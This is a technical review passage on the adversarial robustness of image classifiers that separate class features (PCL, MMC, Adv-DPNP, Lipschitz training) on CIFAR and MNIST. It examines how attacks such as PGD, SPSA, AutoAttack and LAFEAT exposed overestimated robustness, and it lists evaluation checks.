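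A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so the average needs many directions. If the loss is linear and all gradient components are equally large, an average over 128 directions gives the correct sign for only about 58% of the pixel values. With 8,192 directions, the share rises to about 95%.

| SPSA batch size | Untargeted accuracy (%) | Targeted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 57.0 | 69.0 |
| 4,096 | 41.0 | 52.0 |
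| 8,192 | 37.0 | 49.0 |

The last row is very close to the ten-step PGD results on the same defence, which were 36.0% untargeted and 48.7% targeted. Pang and colleagues concluded that the robustness was reliable and not a product of gradient masking.

But their SPSA attack used the same objectives as their PGD attack. As the batch grows, SPSA's estimate approaches the gradient that PGD computes directly, so the two should give similar results whether or not the objective is good. Their agreement suggests that backpropagation computed the gradient correctly, but it does not show that following this gradient finds the adversarial examples that exist. PGD had also not converged, since running the untargeted attack for 50 steps lowered accuracy to 24.8%.

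### Attacking every MMC centre

Tramèr and colleagues chose MMC to represent defences that replace the usual training loss. They write that the original MMC paper did not analyse adaptive attacks and that its PGD attack maximised cross-entropy. But in that paper, Pang and colleagues describe adaptive objectives based on the MMC loss and say they used them for the reported results.

The re-test began with the logits. The largest was usually near 0 and the others were near −200, far lower than in a typical network. These values are consistent with the spacing of MMC's centres, which are a squared distance of about 222 apart when there are ten classes. Gaps this large between logits saturate the softmax.

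Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%, so saturation had kept the attack from finding some adversarial examples. Rescaling did not break the defence completely, so Tramèr and colleagues looked for an objective that matched MMC's nearest-centre rule more closely.

Their final attack minimised the squared distance from the feature to the centre of a chosen class,

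$$\|f(x') - c_i^*\|^2$$

and did this separately for each class $i$. The attack succeeds if any of these runs produces a wrong answer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

This objective is essentially the one Pang and colleagues give for their targeted PGD attack, which left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. Their formula has a single target label, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that Tramèr and colleagues tried every class and kept the best result for each image. An attack may fail to push an image towards "truck" but easily push it towards "dog". The number of steps and other settings may also have differed.

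AutoAttack independently confirmed the failure, with MMC's accuracy falling to 0.00% under its combined attacks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely affected MMC, leaving accuracy at 89.48%, but the same search with targeted DLR reduced it to zero. A better search was enough to remove most of PCL's claimed accuracy, whereas breaking MMC depended on the choice of objective.

The 89.48% is hard to reconcile with the 24% that Tramèr and colleagues started from. Different checkpoints or different handling of very small numbers could explain the gap. The MMC checkpoint in the AutoAttack study had a clean accuracy of 93.52%, compared with 92.7% in the original CIFAR-10 table.

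Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all 13 defences in their study before submitting it. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not respond to the first message. The paper does not name that team, so we cannot tell from it whether MMC's designers accepted the result.

### What this implies for CIFAR-100

The two re-tests of MMC and the AutoAttack test of PCL all used CIFAR-10. AutoAttack's CIFAR-100 results cover only two other defences, both adversarially trained. These studies therefore give no corrected values for the CIFAR-100 accuracies of PCL (25.9%) and MMC (23.4%).

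The CIFAR-100 figures nevertheless deserve little confidence. Mustafa and colleagues trained the same architecture with the same kind of loss on both datasets, and they used the same attack settings, which had greatly overestimated accuracy on CIFAR-10. For MMC, the published CIFAR-100 results already include stronger attacks that reduced accuracy to about 15%, and SPSA with only 128 samples reduced accuracy more than PGD did.

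CIFAR-100 is also usually harder to defend. The two adversarial training methods that Croce and Hein tested on both datasets had accuracies of 54.92% and 53.42% on CIFAR-10, but only 28.42% and 18.95% on CIFAR-100. It would be surprising if PCL and MMC, which have almost no robustness on CIFAR-10, were substantially robust on CIFAR-100.

Judging by related networks, both networks would most likely lose most of their remaining accuracy in a similar re-test, perhaps nearly all of it. The missing results may not match the CIFAR-10 results of 0.28% and 0.00%, because logit sizes, feature distances and the number of available wrong classes all differ between the datasets.

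### Attacks on inner features

PCL separates features at several depths, so its inner layers may resist attack better than its output does. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, developed an attack that targets inner layers directly.

The attacker first freezes the defended network and attaches a small classifier to the output of each residual block, the basic unit of a ResNet. Each classifier averages each of the block's feature maps and passes the averages through one trainable layer, which learns to predict the image's class. The attacker uses these classifiers only to create the altered image, which must still fool the original network.

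The attack then combines the logits of one inner classifier, $z_l$, with those of the network's final layer, $z_o$:

$$z = \beta\,\frac{z_o}{\sigma_o} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{z_l}{\sigma_l}$$

Here $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_l$ are the gaps between the true class's logit and the highest other logit in each set. Dividing by them prevents saturation, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two layers. Each step follows the cross-entropy gradient of the combined logits. If the image already fools the inner classifier, the step uses only the final output. The step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks steadily to zero.

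In a preliminary experiment on seven defences, including PCL, Yu and colleagues attacked only one inner classifier at a time, using 100 steps of PGD. Images that fooled an inner classifier often fooled the complete network too, because the disturbed features passed through all the later layers.

For most defences, the second-to-last residual block was the weakest point. For PCL, it was the sixth from the end, and attacks that used this block converged faster. If the tested network had the published layout, this block was in the middle of the last group of twelve, between the two group outputs where PCL separates the classes. PCL does not act on the blocks between those outputs, but the experiment does not show that this caused the weakness.

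AutoAttack already reduces PCL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.28%, so LAFEAT can hardly lower it further. Its main contribution here is evidence that separating the classes at several depths does not stop an attacker from disturbing the features between those depths. It also gives the attacker a second source of gradients when those from the final layer are uninformative.

### Checks that would have exposed the overestimates

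- Increase the number of steps, and try several step sizes, until accuracy stops falling. The attack must at least be able to cross the whole allowed range.
- Divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and repeat the cross-entropy attack to see whether accuracy drops. Repeat the test with a margin or DLR loss as well.
- Target each wrong class in turn. With 100 classes, start with the ones that have the highest logits on the clean image.
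- Run a gradient-free attack on the defended network itself, with an objective different from the one PGD used, and keep increasing the number of queries.
- Count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack, target and restart.

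## What has to be added for separated features to hold?

PCL, MMC and the other distance-based losses are computed on clean images, but an attacker uses perturbed ones. Two additions deal with perturbed images directly: adversarial training, which computes the loss on attacked images, and Lipschitz training, which limits how far a small change to an image can move its feature.

### Training on attacked images

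Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the defender's. Mustafa and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. The inner part looks for the perturbation that does most damage to the current network. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training uses PGD as an approximation. For each batch, PGD alters the images, and one ordinary weight update then lowers the loss on the altered images. The next batch faces a new attack on the updated network.

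Enlarging the whole feature space lowers PCL without protecting any image, but it raises the cross-entropy if an attacked feature lies on the wrong side of the boundary, because it pushes the feature farther onto that side. To lower the cross-entropy, the network has to move the boundary away from the feature or respond less to the perturbation.

Adding PGD images to PCL training raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 25.9% to 36.1% when Mustafa and colleagues tested it with their own PGD attack at a budget of 0.03. The AutoAttack study did not re-test the network on CIFAR-100. The 10-point rise is the gain over PCL alone and does not measure how much PCL adds to PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 46.7%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no separation term, kept 45.8% under a longer attack at almost the same budget.

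Pang and colleagues made the more useful comparison by training networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images, some with cross-entropy loss and others with MMC loss. The table shows their accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255.

| Attack used in training | Cross-entropy (%) | MMC (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted PGD | 47.8 | 53.5 | 5.7 |
| Untargeted PGD | 53.9 | 55.0 | 1.1 |

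MMC helps most when the test attack differs from the training attack, as Pang and colleagues also say. Most of the advantage disappears once the cross-entropy network has trained on untargeted attacks too. The remaining 1.1 points are uncertain because the attack on MMC maximised the distance to the true centre. Attacks with that objective had made MMC without adversarial training look far more robust than it was.

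### Pulling attacked features towards the centres

Both of these combinations add adversarial training to an existing loss. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, instead designed a loss for attacked images from the start. Their method, Adv-DPNP, gives each class a single vector $c_j$ that serves as both its centre and its weight vector in the final layer. The boundaries therefore cannot drift away from the centres, which can happen when a network learns the centres and weights separately.

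At the start of each pass through the data, training rescales every centre to a length of $\alpha = 40$. The logit of class $j$ is $c_j^\top f/\alpha$, the length of the feature's projection onto the direction of the centre. For one image, the main part of the loss is

$$L_{DPP}(x,y) = -\log p_y(x) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|f(x) - c_y\|^2$$

Adv-DPNP computes cross-entropy plus the centre loss for both the clean image $x$ and its PGD-attacked version $\tilde{x}$, then averages the two results. An attacked feature that moves away from its class centre therefore adds to the loss directly.

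Two more terms complete the loss. One compares the class probabilities for $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ and penalises differences, as TRADES does. The other pushes each centre away from its nearest rival $c_{n(j)}$:

$$L_{DNP} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_j \sum_i \sqrt{|c_{j,i} - c_{n(j),i}|}$$

where $i$ runs over the coordinates of the feature space. The square root makes the push stronger at short range. A coordinate in which two centres differ by 1 receives twice the push of one in which they differ by 4.

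Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues use attacked images to train the layers that compute the features, but do not intend these images to move the centres. They want the centres to reflect clean data so that perturbed features have a stable target. Their published algorithm does not fully achieve this separation, because the update for the centres still contains the term that compares clean and attacked predictions. Attacked images can therefore influence the centres indirectly. The paper reports no run in which attacked images update the centres freely, so the benefit of restricting their influence is unknown.

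The CIFAR-100 comparison used ResNet-18 for every method. All attacks had a budget of 8/255, and PGD took 20 steps of 1/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. AT-HE gives features and weight vectors a fixed length and adds a margin between their angles. For the methods without class centres, the last column gives the angle between the final layer's weight vectors.

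| Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Smallest angle between two centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 45.0° |
| Adversarial training | 57.91 | 29.17 | 24.98 | 53.0° |
| TRADES | 57.99 | 30.17 | 25.06 | 59.5° |
| MART | 53.64 | 29.46 | 25.61 | 50.5° |
| AT-HE | 57.11 | 29.35 | 25.73 | 60.0° |
| Adv-DPNP | 59.77 | 30.80 | 25.39 | 89.5° |

Adversarial training alone raises accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 24.98%. Adv-DPNP adds another 0.41 points, or 41 test images. It leads under PGD but scores below both MART and AT-HE under AutoAttack. Its gain in clean accuracy is clearer, at 1.9 points over plain adversarial training.

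With 100 classes, the widest angle that every pair of class centres can share is about 90.6 degrees, and Adv-DPNP comes within about a degree of it. MART has the most crowded centres of the five robust networks but the second-highest accuracy under AutoAttack. So once a network is adversarially trained, spreading its centres almost as far apart as geometry allows adds very little robustness.

The clusters are less compact than the angles suggest. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues divide the distance from each centre to its nearest rival by the average distance of the features from their own centre, which gives 1.50 for clean images and 1.46 for attacked ones. Centres of length 40 at right angles are about 57 units apart, so clean features lie roughly 38 units from their centre on average, and attacked features about 39. The origin is only slightly farther away, at 40. The attack halves the network's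 accuracy while barely changing the average distance to the centre, so that average is evidently a poor guide to whether a feature has crossed a boundary.

They also checked whether PGD had converged. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 500 lowered accuracy only from 30.80% to 30.24%, and attacking the full Adv-DPNP loss gave an accuracy of 30.74%. PGD had converged, but its objective missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found for another five per cent of the test images. The other adversarially trained networks in the table show similar gaps, of 3.6 to 5.1 points, so the gap is not a sign of unusual gradient masking.

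### Predicting from two kinds of class centre

A network can also use class centres only for its final decision. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) freezes the inner layers of adversarially trained networks and adds a module that classifies by Euclidean distance.

The argument for using distances is that a modest shift of a feature changes its distances to the class centres by a small percentage, but its inner products with most weight vectors by a large one. In a high-dimensional feature space, the feature is nearly perpendicular to most weight vectors, so those inner products are small, while the distances are large.

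But a network decides by comparing scores, so the percentage change in any one score does not determine the outcome. The feature's squared length is the same for every class and cancels, as in MMLDA. Choosing the nearest centre is therefore the same as choosing the highest value of $f^\top c_j - \frac{1}{2}\|c_j\|^2$, which an ordinary final layer with weight vectors $c_j$ and suitable offsets also computes. With fixed centres, a distance rule cannot be more robust than that layer. Any difference in robustness has to come from where training puts the centres and features, or from a weakness in the attack. Wang acknowledges that how this sensitivity affects the final prediction is still an open question.

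In Wang's opening experiment, a ResNet-34 with a distance-based classifier and no adversarial training kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Auto-PGD. This result also calls for caution, because the MMC network withstood Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but lost all its accuracy when the attack used a different objective.

The module itself uses centres that change with the input. It works in four steps:

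1. During training, it keeps a running average of the features of each class, computed with the true labels. These dataset-level centres stay fixed afterwards.
2. For each batch of images, the original final layer predicts a class for every image. The module averages the features that share a predicted class, which gives a second set of centres.
3. A small trained layer mixes the two sets into one centre per class.
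4. Each image receives the class of the nearest mixed centre.

An image's classification can therefore depend on the other images in its batch. At the training batch size of 64, at least 36 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes have no image in the batch, and the formula places their batch centres at the origin.

The second step makes ordinary gradients unreliable. Suppose a batch contains two images predicted as cats, with one-dimensional features 0 and 2, so the cat centre is at 1. A third image has the feature 7 and a cat probability of 49%. If the attacker raises this to 51%, the image becomes a predicted cat and the centre jumps to 3. Before and after the switch, tiny changes in the probability don't move the centre, so the true gradient through the prediction is zero and doesn't reflect the jump.

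The module's code supplies a substitute gradient, called a straight-through estimator. The code computes the answer from hard predictions but computes gradients as if it had used the probabilities. With probabilities as weights, the centre in the example would move only from 2.18 to 2.22. The attacker then follows the slope of a smooth function that differs from the one the module computes. A jump can also make the gradient from one attack step useless for the next.

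Wang therefore proposes a Mixed Surrogate Attack, which runs Auto-PGD on two stand-ins for the module and then feeds the altered images to the real module. The first stand-in is the original final layer, whose predictions determine the batch centres. The second is a smooth copy of the module that uses probabilities throughout. Square Attack also targets the real module, without using gradients.

| Original network | Clean before (%) | Clean after (%) | Robust before (%) | Robust after (%) |
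|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 73.1 | 72.9 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues | 73.6 | 73.6 | 42.7 | 43.1 |
| Jia and colleagues | 65.9 | 65.9 | 31.5 | 33.3 |

These CIFAR-100 results come from a lighter test than standard AutoAttack, with a quarter of the test images, 40 steps instead of 100 and no FAB. The strongest network's gain of 0.4 points is about 10 images out of 2,500. The comparison also favours the module, because Auto-PGD attacks each original network directly but reaches the module only through stand-ins. Wang defines the final score as the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which, taken literally, is more lenient than counting an image as correct only if it survives every attack.

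An ablation on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, gives little support to the idea that distances are robust on their own. The complete module raised robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.6%, but accuracy fell to 55.1% with the distance rule and without the dataset-level centres or the trained mixing layer.

The middle row of the table also shows roughly how high accuracy under attack has reached on CIFAR-100. Wang lists this network, a WideResNet-70-16 published in 2023, as first on the RobustBench leaderboard at a budget of 8/255. The lighter test gives results about half a point above the leaderboard's, so the best listed accuracy under AutoAttack was about 42%. Wang's paper dates from June 2026, and the ranking may be somewhat older. The leading network uses adversarial training and an ordinary final layer. It is much larger than the ResNet-18 in the Adv-DPNP study and leads it by about 17 points,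 far more than separation added in that study.

### Limiting how far a feature can move

Lipschitz training tackles the sensitivity of the network without running an attack. Khan and colleagues create a neighbour $x'$ of each training image by adding random Gaussian noise, then add a penalty to the cross-entropy:

$$L_{Lip} = \max\big(0,\; \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2 - L^2\|x' - x\|^2\big)$$

The penalty is zero if the feature moves at most $L$ times as far as the image, and otherwise grows with the excess. $L$ was 0.032, and the penalty was multiplied by 10. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. Each batch uses fresh noise, so over time training covers many directions around every image.

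They then froze the network and compared three ways of classifying its features. The first was the linear layer from training. The second was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier fitted to leave a wide margin between classes. The third, GLVQ (Generalized Learning Vector Quantization), picks the nearest of ten class prototypes. It stores each prototype as an image and uses the same network to map it into feature space.

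On MNIST, a network combining GLVQ with Lipschitz training kept about 52.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.20. All three classifiers without Lipschitz training fell to nearly zero under the same attack. The combined network kept about 81% under FGSM, which takes only one step, so even this network is about 28 points less accurate when the attacker takes many steps.

The C&W attack allows a comparison of all three classifiers. In this table, a longer change means that the network is harder to fool.

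| Classifier | MNIST, average C&W change | MNIST with Lipschitz training | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 with Lipschitz training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.91 | 1.79 | 78.97 | 76.31 |
| SVM | 0.91 | 1.79 | 78.79 | 76.82 |
| GLVQ | 1.57 | 2.93 | 79.18 | 76.49 |

On MNIST, Lipschitz training almost doubles the change an attack needs to fool each classifier, and GLVQ requires the largest change both with and without it. The benefit is much weaker on CIFAR-10. GLVQ with Lipschitz training had the highest accuracy under PGD there, but the average C&W change was 0.194 with or without it. The paper contradicts itself on the linear layer and the SVM, reporting a clear improvement on CIFAR-10 at small budgets in its results section but none in its discussion.

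The composition theorem applies equally to an SVM and GLVQ with the same margin in feature space, so Khan and colleagues expected similar benefits from both and could not explain the difference. The attack may have contributed, because it maximised cross-entropy against the linear layer and the SVM but the GLVQ loss against GLVQ.

Khan and colleagues also describe a mistake that other evaluators could easily repeat. In early experiments with $L = 1$, they included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attacker maximised, which made the network look much more robust than it was. The penalty is part of the training loss but is not used when the network classifies an input. Khalid and Paaßen also used $L = 1$ in the shorter conference paper, where they tested only FGSM. Khan and colleagues later found that the penalty is almost inactive for any $L$ above about 0.7, so it is hard to see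 how the penalty could have caused the gains in the conference paper. They do not say whether the mistake affected those results.

### Why this does not give a guaranteed radius

The composition theorem requires a limit on the stretch that holds for every image within the radius. Training penalises violations at random neighbours but does not rule them out. At the end of training, the feature still moved too far for 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the average stretch was 0.081, two and a half times the target.

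An attacker would probably do better than these random samples, as PGD did against Su and colleagues' collapsed clusters. A network could satisfy the limit on every sampled pair and still be vulnerable in directions the samples missed. Khan and colleagues therefore call their robustness empirical. They used PGD with one random start and did not run AutoAttack.

Some nearest-centre classifiers do have a proven radius, because they measure distances between the image and the prototypes directly in the input space, without a trained network. The hypothesis margin is then a guaranteed radius. If an image is 5 units from the nearest prototype of its own class and 9 from the nearest prototype of any other, the margin is half the difference, or 2. A change of less than 2 units keeps the first distance below 7 and the second above 7, so the predicted class stays the same. This follows from the distances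 alone, so it holds for any attack that stays within the margin.

Khan and colleagues describe the best-known results of this kind. A classifier by Voráček and Hein (2022) is 97.3% accurate on clean MNIST images, and its proven accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58 is about 6 points higher than that of an earlier GLVQ method. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this radius covers changes of up to 0.056 in every pixel, much less than the 0.20 allowed in the PGD test.

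Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of how photographs differ in content, which is why researchers put a network in front of the prototypes. For CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein instead used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. Their classifier had 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% proven accuracy under a limit on LPIPS. The 40.5% is not comparable with AutoAttack results at 8/255, because that attack limits the change to each pixel rather than LPIPS.

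### The cost in accuracy and computation

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy and requires more computation. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 from 76.24% to 57.91%, and Adv-DPNP recovered about a tenth of that drop. With ten PGD steps per batch, training computes ten gradients to create the attack and one to update the weights, so it takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Adv-DPNP also processes the clean images, which adds more.

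Larger networks lose less clean accuracy. The leading CIFAR-100 network classified 73.6% of clean images correctly in Wang's test, but such networks need far more computation. According to Wang, the leading CIFAR-10 network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. Wang's module needs only one or two passes through the data on a single graphics card, because the large network stays frozen. It lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.1 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10.

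Lipschitz training adds only one forward pass per batch, but enforcing the limit more strictly lowers clean accuracy, especially on harder images. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 reduced the share of sampled pairs that violated the limit from 100% to 40%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 67.0%. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the same increase reduced clean accuracy from 76.4% to 30.7%, and 13% of sampled pairs still violated the limit.
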